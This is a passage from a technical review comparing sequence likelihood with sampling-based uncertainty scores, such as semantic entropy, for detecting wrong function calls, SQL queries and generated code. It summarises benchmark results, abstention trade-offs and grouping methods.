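|---|---|---|
| Simple | just under 92% | 96% |
| Multiple | 90% | 95% |
| Parallel | 84% | 90% |
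| Parallel-multiple | 79% | 86% |

On the two sets with irrelevant functions, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, from 75% to 85% and from 80% to 90%.

To achieve these gains, the system withholds many correct calls. Of 100 parallel-multiple requests, a model gets 79 right and 21 wrong. Abstaining on 30 leaves about 60 right and 10 wrong, so the system stops 11 errors but withholds 19 correct calls. Under Broecker and colleagues' scoring rule, the total falls from 58 points to about 50. Withholding 30% is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong call is more than about 1.7 times the benefit of a right one. On simple requests, where errors are rarer, this threshold is between four and five times. Bank transfers easily meet both conditions, but playing music may not. Withholding fewer calls would lower the threshold, provided the most uncertain calls are also the most often wrong.

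Even a system that kept only its most certain 10% of calls would make some mistakes. Ye and colleagues found that accuracy on those calls was about 98% for simple and multiple requests, 95% for parallel ones and 93% for parallel-multiple ones.

The comparison with sampling also changes when a system rejects only a small share of calls. With up to 30% of calls rejected, AST-based semantic entropy had a higher PRR than plain G-NLL on all eight answerable sets, by 0.02 to 0.04, and scored 0.43 against 0.40 on the pooled answerable tasks. G-NLL did better on both sets with irrelevant functions. The G-NLL variant used for the abstention figures closed most of the gap and had the best result on seven of the ten sets. With up to half the calls rejected, plain G-NLL and semantic entropy were almost level on the pooled tasks, at 0.46 and 0.45. Ye and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance.

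Over the whole range of rejection rates, however, G-NLL did much better, with a normalised area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) of 0.37, against 0.52 for AST-based semantic entropy. Ties probably explain some of the difference, since semantic entropy can't order the calls on which all ten samples agree. That ordering matters little to a developer who wants to stop only the worst 10% or 20% of calls. For that developer, plain G-NLL showed no advantage over sampling on this benchmark, except that it needs fewer samples.

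A threshold may also stop working when the requests change. Malagnino and colleagues chose thresholds using requests written by experts and applied them to requests from real users. With token entropy, the threshold blocked 15.5% of necessary calls instead of the intended 5%. A developer should therefore choose the threshold using requests like those the system will receive.

### Untested scores and settings

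The sampling scores in the benchmark measure agreement or entropy over groups of calls. Ye and colleagues didn't test scores based on graded similarity between samples, such as those of Lin and colleagues, or hybrids such as CoCoA. Some of these methods beat semantic entropy on free text. They also didn't test confidence stated as a number. In the first version of their abstract, Ye and colleagues concluded that multi-sample methods such as semantic entropy offered "no clear advantage" for function calls. Their November 2026 revision limits this conclusion to the entropy-based methods they evaluated, which fits the evidence better.

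Broecker and colleagues built a filter that combines repeated sampling with other signals. They had small models repeat each call up to five times and trained a classifier on the variation between the calls, the token probabilities and the models' internal states. The table gives their score for Llama 3.2 3B on two datasets they didn't use for training. The score is right calls minus wrong calls, as a share of the total.

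| Information available to the filter | APIGen (synthetic requests) | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.342 | 0.025 |
| Text of the repeated calls | 0.453 | 0.042 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.532 | 0.217 |
| Text, token probabilities and internal states | 0.541 | 0.229 |

On the irrelevance task, variation in the text barely helped, but adding token probabilities helped a great deal. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that G-NLL leads most clearly on that task. But Broecker and colleagues didn't compare the filter with the likelihood of a single call, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the repeated calls were necessary.

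Classifiers can also detect errors from a model's internal states alone. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers, called probes, for 18 models. The probes caught various kinds of wrong call, including arguments with the correct type but the wrong value, and could generalise to kinds of error absent from their training data. Probes avoid the extra computation of sampling, but they need labelled calls and access to the model's internals.

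The benchmark also leaves out the strongest models. Ye and colleagues explain that most of these don't provide token probabilities and the open ones were too large for the team's hardware. Single-turn calls may be too easy for such models anyway. According to Patil and colleagues, the best models already excelled at them in 2025, while memory and long sequences of decisions remained difficult. The project's documentation, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists simple, multiple and parallel calls under its first version and multi-turn tasks under its third.

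Ye and colleagues expect G-NLL's advantage to carry over to other settings because function calls always have a constrained format, though they warn that errors accumulate over several turns. Later results on multi-turn tasks, reported in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026), don't support this expectation. Five models completed the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks and three sets of customer-service tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan scored each greedy run by its token probabilities, by its agreement with three sampled runs, and by the model's own assessment.

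On the leaderboard's tasks, P(True) had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85 without using any sampled runs, and stated confidence reached 0.885 for one model. Agreement between runs scored about 0.71 to 0.77 for four of the five models. The product of the token probabilities in a turn, averaged over turns, scored only 0.52 to 0.66. Over all four sets of tasks, the best token-probability score for each model and set, chosen with hindsight, had an average AUROC of 0.628. The best score based on agreement between actions averaged 0.705.

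Many of the individual results are uncertain, since one of the sets has only 50 tasks. None of the methods for combining turns sums the negative log-likelihoods over the whole run, which would be the closest equivalent of G-NLL. Still, sampling may have an advantage in conversations that it lacks for single calls. Each sampled run includes new replies from a simulated user and new results from the functions, so it can show how a small early difference leads to failure later. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation fixed and resampled only the next action, the AUROC was at most 0.588 in a test with GPT-4o mini on airline tasks.

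## Why extra samples add little in function calls

Ten samples can improve on one greedy output only if they add information missing from its token probabilities. They often do for free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A function call has a fixed format and takes its names from the prompt, so samples add less. Ye and colleagues examined this explanation, and also whether the scores wrongly treat calls as the same or different and whether syntax tokens distort the likelihood.

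### Where a call's uncertainty lies

Across the eight models, the average token in a function call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to Natural Questions. Sampled function calls also formed fewer groups by meaning, 3.4 on average compared with 6.4 for the question answers. Syntax accounts for some of the difference in probability. If about 46% of a call's tokens were syntax with a probability of 1, the others would average 0.94, still far above 0.71.

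A high average token probability doesn't guarantee that samples agree. A 30-token call can average 0.97 even if two tokens have a probability of only 0.55, and then only 30% of samples would reproduce the greedy text. Disagreement is also fairly common. Ten samples can form at most ten groups, so an average of 3.4 groups means that more than a quarter of requests produced at least two.

What matters more is where the uncertainty lies. In an example from the paper, Qwen 2.5 7B had to look up events in French history and value two sculptures by Rodin. The mistake came at the end of its last call:

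`get_sculpture_value(sculpture="The Kiss", artist="Auguste Rodin", year=1882)`

The function accepts a sculpture and an artist, but no year. Fewer than five tokens in the output were noticeably uncertain. One was a choice between double and single quotation marks, which mean the same thing. Another was `year`, but the second most likely token, `specific`, had a much lower probability and would also have started an argument name that the function doesn't accept.

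All the samples repeated the wrong call and differed only in details such as quotation marks. Grouped by meaning, they have a semantic entropy of zero, which indicates complete certainty. Grouping them by exact text would have given a higher entropy, but only because of those details. The greedy call's likelihood does reflect the model's slight uncertainty about `year`, but one example can't show whether that is enough to rank the call as less certain than most correct ones.

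This kind of error is also rare. In the tests by Yeats and colleagues, Qwen3 8B invented a function or argument name in 0.4% of its outputs, but gave a wrong argument value in 5.5%. An automatic check against the function's description can catch an invented argument, but not a plausible wrong value. It is therefore more useful to know whether samples also agree on wrong values.

### When all the samples agree

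As a hypothetical example, suppose only one token is uncertain in each of two calls, with a probability of 0.97 in the first call and 0.999 in the second. G-NLL is 0.030 for the first call and 0.001 for the second, so it ranks the first as less certain every time.

The probability that all ten samples agree is 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74, for the first call and 0.99 for the second. Both calls therefore tie with an entropy of zero about 73% of the time. A higher temperature or more samples would break many of these ties. The table assumes that each uncertain token has only one alternative, and its last column counts a tie as half.

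| Sampling | First call unanimous | Both calls unanimous | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 samples, temperature 1 | 74% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 samples, temperature 1.5 | 39% | 35% | 77% |
| 30 samples, temperature 1 | 40% | 39% | 79% |

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that, at a single token position, the expected number of different tokens in any fixed number of samples approaches 1 as the probability of the top token approaches 1. Sampling short answers produces similar duplicates, but long function calls can produce them too.

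Ties lower the AUROC only to the extent that another score could order the tied calls. As before, let r and c be the shares of wrong and right outputs on which all the samples agree, and let a be the AUROC of likelihood within this unanimous set. Using likelihood to break the ties would raise the AUROC by

rc(a − ½).

For example, with r = 0.3, c = 0.6 and a = 0.65, the gain is 0.027, about the same as G-NLL's lead of 0.02 over the best semantic entropy on the pooled answerable tasks. AUROCs for unanimous calls alone would show whether ties account for the lead, but Ye and colleagues didn't report them.

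*Semantic Energy* ran this test on free-text questions. When all the samples had the same meaning, semantic entropy was always zero, so its AUROC was 0.5. For Qwen3 8B, these unanimous answers were wrong in 25% of cases on TriviaQA and 44% on a set of Chinese questions. A score based on the samples' raw logits reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two question sets, so the logits contained some information about which unanimous answers were wrong. But the score used logits rather than probabilities and averaged them over all the samples, so the result doesn't establish how well the likelihood of one greedy call would do.

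A model can also repeat the same wrong function call in every sample. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) gave each request to a model three times and compared the function names and arguments. The requests involved arithmetic, personal finance, health and similar calculations. Disagreement among the samples revealed 79% of the wrong calls by gpt-oss-20b, 73% by Llama 3.1 8B and only 45% by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

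At least 99% of the calls this method flagged were wrong, so correct calls almost never varied. That is hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' average of 3.4 groups, since most of the calls in their benchmark were correct. The tests used different requests and compared calls differently, so the share of unanimous errors may differ between them.

Concentrated probability also harms sampling when scores don't tie. Predictive entropy averages the samples' negative log-likelihoods without grouping them, so it rarely produces ties. Yet in the benchmark it had a lower AUROC than the average negative log-likelihood of the greedy call on all ten sets of requests, by 0.01 to 0.05. Both scores are length-normalised, so normalisation can't explain the difference.

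Chance can probably produce large differences in predictive entropy estimates between function calls. In the illustration, the first call's true entropy is 0.13 nats. If all ten samples follow the greedy call, the estimate is 0.03, but if one takes the rival token, it is 0.38. Two calls with identical probabilities can therefore get very different scores. When probability is concentrated on one call, semantic entropy gives many tied scores, and predictive entropy depends heavily on a few rare samples.

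### Higher temperatures and more samples

If a lack of variety is the problem, more varied samples should help. Ye and colleagues tested this with the version of semantic entropy that groups calls by abstract syntax tree (AST). They first varied the temperature with ten samples, then varied the number of samples at temperature 1. The AUROCs in the table are the original values plus the published changes.

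| Requests | Original setting | Temperature 1.5 | 30 samples | G-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Multiple | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Parallel | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Parallel-multiple | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| All four | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Simple and irrelevance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| All five | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

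On the answerable tasks, either change brings semantic entropy level with G-NLL or slightly ahead of it. The two changes also produce similar gains on the pooled tasks (0.04 and 0.03), as the illustration would suggest. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which makes samples more alike, reduces the pooled AUROC by 0.05. These results are the best evidence that too little variety among the samples limits how well sampling works on answerable requests.

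The advantage at temperature 1.5 is less certain than it may appear from the table. Ye and colleagues measured each setting on the same requests, so picking the best one afterwards favours sampling. A developer would have to choose the temperature on separate requests. Ye and colleagues also didn't test whether the small leads over G-NLL were significant.

Raising the temperature further, to 2, returns the pooled AUROC to its original level, and at 3 it is 0.01 lower. A likely reason is that small changes in token probabilities add up over a long call. If a call has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999 and a single rival, 95% of samples reproduce it exactly at temperature 1, but fewer than 1% do at temperature 3. Samples then disagree even when the model is almost certain. The results partly fit this explanation. Simple requests, which need only one call, still gain 0.02 at temperature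 3, whereas parallel-multiple requests lose 0.03.

Drawing more samples avoids this problem but takes more computation. Compared with ten samples, five lower the pooled AUROC by 0.03 and thirty raise it by 0.03, with no further gain at forty. Generating ten samples per request for the whole benchmark took three hours on four graphics processors, while the greedy outputs took about 40 minutes.

Outside function calling, sample count seems to matter less. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that AUROC stayed largely stable between 5 and 25 samples for a Llama model on Natural Questions. This contrast supports the explanation, since answers to those questions vary enough for a few samples to reveal the variation.

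Temperature also affects semantic entropy outside function calls. In one test in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), its AUROC rose from 0.548 at temperature 0.3 to 0.773 at temperature 1.4. Samples at a low temperature can be too alike in any task, so the temperature results alone don't show that function calls differ from other tasks.

### Deciding which calls are the same

Semantic entropy might also do poorly because it groups the samples badly. When Ye and colleagues grouped calls from Qwen 2.5 7B with the original DeBERTa entailment test, the AUROC on the pooled answerable requests was 0.60, compared with 0.75 when they grouped calls by exact text. The entailment comparisons also added hours of processing.

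The paper concludes that entailment is the wrong test for function calls. For instance, the right and wrong division calls in the earlier example contain the same words and numbers but do different things. The experiment covered only one model, but the gap of 0.15 is large. Anyone who applied the original method unchanged to function calls could wrongly blame sampling for a failure in how the samples were grouped.

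Bad entailment judgements can't explain the benchmark's main result, though, because the main comparison didn't use them. It used exact text matching, which has the opposite fault of separating calls that differ only in spacing, quotation marks or argument order. AST grouping removes these false differences by treating the arguments as a set of names and values. It raised the pooled AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74. The median gain over the eight models was also 0.02 (p = 0.055). The median change was positive on nine of the ten sets but significant only on parallel requests, where it was 0.014.

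After AST grouping, semantic entropy, discrete semantic entropy and self-consistency all scored 0.74 on the pooled tasks, so the choice of formula mattered less than the grouping. This would be expected if most samples fall into one large group, because all three measures then mainly reflect how many samples fall outside it.

AST grouping can still separate calls that do the same thing. For example, one function in the benchmark computes the properties of a triangle and has an optional argument, `get_area`, which is true by default. Setting it to true has the same effect as leaving it out, but AST grouping puts the two calls in different groups because their arguments differ. Ye and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. Grouping calls by what they do, instead of by their arguments, could show whether better grouping would bring a further gain.

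With function calls, the bigger problem is that all the samples fall into one group, and better grouping cannot separate samples that really are the same. Nguyen and colleagues found that long free-text answers often cause the opposite problem, because nearly every sample forms its own group.

### Leaving out syntax tokens

G-NLL can also rank calls incorrectly because it includes uncertainty about formatting. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the quotation mark in a correct call and 0.8 to an argument value in a wrong call. If all other tokens have probability 1, G-NLL is 0.51 for the correct call and 0.22 for the wrong one, so the correct call is ranked as more uncertain. Excluding the quotation mark from the score would fix the ranking.

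Ye and colleagues therefore define semantically meaningful tokens as those at which the model chooses between continuations that are likely to make the call right or wrong. These tokens decide whether to make a call, which function to use, which arguments to include, what values to give them, and how many calls and arguments there are. The adapted score adds up the negative log-probabilities of these tokens only:

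G-NLL_SMT = −Σ log pₜ, over the meaningful tokens t

A program selects the tokens from the format of the output, without access to the right answer. For calls written as a Python list, it applies these rules to each token in order:

1. Count the first token of the output and any token that contains a round bracket or a comma.
2. Count a token as part of an argument's value if it follows an equals sign or another value token.
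3. Count the first token of each argument name.
4. Count the first token of each function name.
5. Leave out everything else.

In the Rodin example, the rules keep `year` and `1882` but leave out the token that opens a list with a quotation mark. Ministral writes its calls in JSON, so it needs separate rules, which select 54% of its tokens. Writing such rules takes little effort. GPT-5.2 produced a version for Ministral from a few examples and the Python rules, and the resulting AUROCs differed by only 0.001 on average.

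The fourth rule has a weakness when function names start with the same token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 15 functions that included `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`. The first token of all four names is `get`, so the choice between them comes at a later token, which the rule leaves out. If a model is unsure which of these functions to use, the adapted score may not reflect that uncertainty.

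On the pooled answerable tasks, leaving out syntax tokens raised the mean AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78. But the median change over the eight models was 0.000 (p = 0.641), so the higher mean must come from larger gains on some models. Over the ten sets of requests, the median change was positive on four, negative on four and zero on two. There is no good evidence that the score without syntax tokens generally ranks calls better.

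Removing syntax helped somewhat more when the system had to reject its least certain calls. With up to half the calls rejected, the prediction-rejection ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.51 on the pooled tasks, and it rose on all the other sets too. Ye and colleagues suggest that removing syntax mainly improves the ranking of the most uncertain calls, which has a limited effect on AUROC. They didn't test whether these gains were statistically significant.

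Calibration improved more clearly. The calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091 on the pooled tasks, and it fell on nine of the ten sets. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the product of all the token probabilities usually underestimated accuracy, and removing any token with a probability below 1 raises the product. Removing the same number of tokens at random might also have helped, so better calibration doesn't prove that the omitted tokens were noise.

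Syntax noise would make G-NLL worse, so it can't explain why sampling fails to beat it. Correcting both methods for formatting leaves G-NLL's lead on the pooled tasks unchanged at 0.04 (AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.74).

### Confident calls to unsuitable functions

A lack of variety among samples is a much weaker explanation when no available function fits the request. On simple requests mixed with irrelevant functions, raising the temperature to 1.5 didn't improve semantic entropy, and with thirty samples it was still 0.04 behind G-NLL.

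Part of the problem seems to lie in the grouping step. Adding irrelevant functions to the simple requests raised the AUROC of G-NLL from 0.77 to 0.81 and that of predictive entropy from 0.72 to 0.79, while AST-based semantic entropy stayed at 0.75. Predictive entropy uses the same ten samples as semantic entropy but keeps their absolute likelihoods, which semantic entropy loses when it rescales the groups' probabilities. That loss would explain the results if models tend to repeat unsuitable calls while giving them lower likelihoods than suitable ones. But it doesn't explain why a higher temperature brings no benefit.

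Entropy also ignores what the differing samples contain. When no function fits, a sample that makes no call is better evidence of a mistake than one that changes an argument. Malagnino and colleagues used the share of five samples that made no call as a score. It stopped 26.5% of unsuitable calls and blocked 2.6% of necessary ones. AST-based semantic entropy, also with five samples, stopped fewer unsuitable calls and blocked more necessary ones, so the samples contained some useful information that the entropy didn't capture.

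Many unsuitable calls show little sign of doubt in either the samples or the token probabilities. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) identifies a possible cause, which it calls structural alignment bias. Models are more likely to call an irrelevant function when the details in the request fit its parameters. The body-mass-index calculator in the earlier example takes a height as input, and the request about a triangle supplies one. Once the model has started the call, that argument may be easy to fill in, which would give its tokens high probabilities. The paper shows that the bias exists but not whether it comes from general training or from training on function calls.

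Malagnino and colleagues built the internal check described earlier by using contrasting words, such as "irrelevant" and "relevant", to find a direction in a model's internal activity that represents whether a function suits the request. They compared this check with other scores on the Berkeley leaderboard and two other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of unsuitable calls each score stopped when it blocked exactly 5% of necessary calls.

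| Score | Berkeley leaderboard | RelyToolBench | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 20.6 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Average token entropy | 34.9 | 15.0 | 6.9 |
| Internal signal of poor fit | 38.1 | 50.6 | 18.6 |
| P(True) | 37.2 | 19.2 | 34.7 |

On RelyToolBench, the internal signal stopped about half the unsuitable calls, but token probabilities did little to identify them. That result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which made 68 unsuitable calls, while the other five models made 6 to 11 each. On MetaTool, where the model chooses among ten similar plugins, P(True) did best.

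A further experiment by the same team supports distinguishing a model's uncertainty about what to write from a poor fit between the function and the request. When they replaced the right function with another from the same field that couldn't do the job, such as a hotel availability check for a booking request, the signal of poor fit rose in all four models they tested, and by more than the signal of uncertainty. Keeping the right function but making an argument ambiguous, for example by asking for "2 (2 or 4) nights", mainly raised the signal of uncertainty.

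The same may be true of errors on requests that do have a suitable function. Yeats and colleagues compared their probes of internal activity with the perplexity of the call. Perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters (standard deviation 0.22 between models) and 0.80 for models with 70 billion. The probes mostly scored above 0.80 and did better on the larger models, but they had the advantage of labelled calls.

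For each function, Wu and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity over only a few example requests, then measured how close a new request's activity was to each average. When a request was about equally close to two functions, the call was more likely to be wrong. On the Berkeley leaderboard, this signal predicted wrong calls with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79 for three models, before the models had written anything. Repeated sampling can capture such information only if that information changes the token probabilities.

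## Database queries, program code and data extraction

Database queries, programs and records extracted from documents also have strict formats, as function calls do. If extra samples add little for function calls because token probabilities are concentrated, sequence likelihood should do well wherever the format leaves almost no choice in how to write the answer. Sampling should help more where many differently written outputs are equally correct, such as programs that behave the same way. SQL, the standard language for database queries, falls between these cases because it has few keywords and takes its table and column names from the prompt, but the same question often has several correct queries.

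### Likelihood and agreement on database queries

To compare sampled queries, researchers usually run them and group those that return the same rows. This can group queries with different meanings. For example, the conditions `score > 60` and `score >= 60` return the same rows in any database where nobody scored exactly 60. Grading has the same weakness because it compares a query's result with that of a reference query. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) gives an example in which a query with the condition `CPK > 250` counts as correct although the reference has `CPK >= 250`.

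The same paper compares token probabilities with agreement between results. It uses two sets of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and the queries in BIRD are longer and harder. The table gives AUROCs averaged over GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Score | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all token probabilities | 0.697 | 0.712 |
| Average of all token probabilities | 0.629 | 0.752 |
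| Product, SQL-aware | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Average, SQL-aware | 0.643 | 0.800 |
| Share of samples with the same result | 0.673 | 0.703 |
| Stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.566 |

The plain product, which ranks queries as G-NLL does, beat agreement in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, though often narrowly. The SQL-aware product beat it in all eight, by 0.02 to 0.08.

The SQL-aware scores leave out tokens that can't change the result, such as extra spaces and optional keywords, and add up the probabilities of interchangeable tokens. If a model gives `!=` a probability of 0.5 and the equivalent `<>` a probability of 0.4, the step counts as 0.9. This achieves part of the effect of semantic grouping without a second sample, but it works best for alternatives at a single step and can't easily account for a query that uses a subquery instead of a join. On BIRD, leaving out irrelevant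 tokens contributed most to the score's performance, followed by merging upper and lower case.

These figures exclude queries that the database can't run. When Entezari Maleki and colleagues included them for GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek, the plain product fell to 0.573 and 0.511 on BIRD, while agreement stayed at 0.670 and 0.660. A query that names a missing column can apparently have high token probabilities, but it has no result for other samples to match. Running the single query catches such failures, so likelihood's lead on BIRD requires one execution but no extra samples.

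Other evidence suggests that sequence likelihood and sampling perform about equally well. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o mini write eight queries at a temperature of 0.7 for each of 800 BIRD questions, and graded the most common query. The average log-probability of that query's tokens had an AUROC of 0.669, and the share of samples with identical text had an AUROC of 0.675, a difference well within the margin of error. Unlike G-NLL, this likelihood score is length-normalised.

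In Richardson's test, grouping queries by result or structure did not beat comparing their raw text. Agreement between results scored 0.613, and agreement between query structures, the closest equivalent of AST grouping, scored 0.619. Both should have beaten raw text if sampling's weakness were that it separates equivalent queries. One possible reason they didn't is that different wrong queries can return the same result by chance, such as no rows. Small differences in wording may also indicate uncertainty that comparing results misses.

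### Sum, average and clause frequencies

The choice between adding and averaging log-probabilities can matter more than the choice between one sample and many. *Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) used four open models to assign token probabilities to queries that, in most cases, another model had written. On Spider, the product of the probabilities had AUROCs of 0.746 to 0.797, compared with 0.539 to 0.620 for the length-normalised version. The product also did better on BIRD, by 0.05 to 0.10. It beat the plain average there too, which conflicts with the results of Entezari Maleki and colleagues.

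They also compared each query with alternatives. An OpenAI model wrote ten structurally different queries for the same question, and the score was the likelihood of the original query minus that of the best alternative with a different result. On Spider the AUROC barely changed (0.747, compared with 0.746 for likelihood alone), and on BIRD it fell from 0.730 to 0.701. The ten queries were not random samples, because the model was asked for variety, but they did supply the alternatives that a single likelihood lacks.

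The scale that turns these likelihoods into accurate probabilities differs between databases. With a threshold of 0.9, a system using one of the likelihood scores would have accepted 41% of the correct Spider queries if it had learned the scale from other databases, and 57% if it had learned it from the same database. It would also have accepted more wrong queries in the second case.

Samples helped when researchers compared them clause by clause. In *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated ten queries by random sampling and ten by beam search, kept the one with the highest likelihood, and counted how many of the outputs contained each of its clauses. In one example, the query selected the shipment number instead of the invoice number, and only 15% of the outputs contained that clause. They combined these frequencies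 with the likelihood in a logistic regression fitted to about 1,000 labelled questions.

| Dataset and model | Likelihood | Likelihood and clause frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5 3B | 0.720 | 0.779 |
| Spider, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.712 | 0.748 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.665 | 0.717 |

The gains of 0.04 to 0.06 are consistent, but they may not come entirely from agreement, because a regression with many inputs can also learn which kinds of clause tend to go wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't test the frequencies without the likelihood, so the experiment doesn't compare sampling with likelihood directly. In the same study, perplexity scored 0.613 for Llama 3.1 8B on Spider, about 0.10 below the product.

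The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) concludes that scores based on token probabilities generally separate correct queries from incorrect ones better than text-only scores do. It uses the same categories as Entezari Maleki and colleagues, so it may not be independent evidence.

### Misread questions and doubtful labels

Many wrong queries run without errors but answer a different question. Venkat and Anjali (2026) describe a typical case in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*. Asked how many sites in a state hold a chemical, a model counts the rows whose location column names the state and gets 2. The correct answer is 213. The model misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site's identifier. A model that relies on the location column may do so in every sample,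 and with high token probabilities.

Asking a strong model to check the query can work better than using likelihood or agreement between samples. In Richardson's test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the queries with AUROCs of 0.770 and 0.776, and combining the two raised this to 0.822. At a target error rate of 20%, the system could answer 9% of the questions using GPT-4o's judgement, but only 1% using agreement between samples. Ramachandran and Sarawagi found that the results depend on the judge's ability. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether queries were correct with an AUROC of 0.804 on Spider and 0.796 on BIRD, but the 8B version scored 0.489 and 0.588, far below the scores from its own likelihoods.

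Venkat and Anjali tested agreement on a newer model, GPT-5.1, with five samples per question. On Spider, the share of samples whose result matched the returned answer had an AUROC of 0.749. Averaging this share with the model's own estimate of the probability that the answer was right raised the AUROC to 0.837. Their audit covers agreement and various automatic checks, and does not show how well likelihood would have performed.

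It also raises doubts about the labels in all these experiments. GPT-5.1 got 54.2% of the questions right under BIRD's rule, which requires identical results. The rule rejects some good answers, such as a name instead of an identification number or 0.83 instead of 83%, and some of the reference queries are wrong. Venkat and Anjali therefore had another model grade the answers. Adding the model's own estimate helped less under BIRD's rule than under this grading.

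### Programs that behave alike

Two programs can share almost no text and still do the same thing. One might add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. For the inputs 0, 1 and 5, both return 0, 1 and 15. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls such a list of outputs an execution signature and groups programs with the same signature. A faulty loop that stops one number early returns 0, 0 and 10, so it gets its own group. If 0 were the only test input, all three programs would be in the same group. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike, so test inputs give only an approximation.

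Text entailment is a poor way to group programs by meaning, as it is for function calls. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) reports inconsistent groupings of code, and suggests that entailment models may respond to shared variable names or syntax instead of what the code does. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that an entailment model put most programs in a single group, which leaves little variation for entropy to measure.

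They replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether two programs would return the same outputs for all valid inputs. When it called two programs equivalent, running them confirmed this 93% to 97% of the time. Five models each wrote one greedy program and ten samples at a temperature of 1 for each of 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Scores based on equivalent behaviour had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and language. The table gives the results for the 1,055 Python problems. The "most uncertain step" score uses the entropy of the most spread-out token distribution in the greedy program, and the last column uses the share of samples that behave like that program.

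| Model | Likelihood, length-normalised | Most uncertain step | Same behaviour, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.580 | 0.770 | 0.826 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.691 | 0.766 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.761 | 0.797 | 0.859 |
| GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.768 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.859 |

Sampling beat the best token-probability score for each model by 0.056 to 0.094, even though picking the best score after seeing the results favours single-output methods. The comparison's main gap is that its likelihood score appears to be length-normalised. On SQL, the plain product of token probabilities often did much better than the length-normalised version, so G-NLL might have reduced sampling's lead. The sampling score also requires both ten samples and a capable model to compare the programs.

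The problem that alternative wordings cause for sequence likelihood in free text should be severe in programs, because each arbitrary choice lowers a program's likelihood. If a correct program has ten variable names, each chosen from two equally likely options, those choices add 6.93 nats to its negative log-likelihood. A single token that makes another program incorrect adds only 0.51 nats if the token's probability is 0.6.

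An earlier study, *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025), found an even larger advantage for sampling, but its likelihood baseline looks unreliable. Sharma and David drew five programs per problem and grouped them by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of specific inputs. They treated two programs as equivalent if the software found no difference within ten seconds. On easy problems with GPT-3.5, the entropy over groups had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests passed, compared with only 0.17 for the probability of the top program. Weighting the samples equally instead of by likelihood worked nearly as well (−0.51).

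The entropy score made the right decision about whether to accept a program 81.2% of the time, and the probability score 36.5%. Either accepting every program or rejecting every program would be right at least half the time, so the threshold for the probability must have worked very badly. The paper's entropy formula also omits the usual weighting by probability. In the paper's example, three groups with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001 score about 7.4, although the ordinary entropy is close to zero. The score therefore depends heavily on the number of groups.

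### Is there a rule for structured outputs?

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that likelihood matches or beats sampling on structured outputs. Code is structured, but sampling beats likelihood on it by a wider margin than G-NLL beats sampling on function calls. The number of equivalent forms doesn't fully explain the differences either. SQL allows many correct forms of a query, yet grouping queries by the results they return did not give sampling a consistent lead.

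How much the wrong outputs differ from one another may also matter. Suppose a model is right half the time on both a programming problem and a database question. Its faulty programs all fail in different ways, while its faulty queries all rest on the same misreading. If the greedy output is right, about half the samples agree with it on either task. If it is wrong, no sample agrees with it on the programming problem, but about half still do on the database question. Agreement therefore separates right programs from wrong ones perfectly but can't distinguish right queries from wrong ones.

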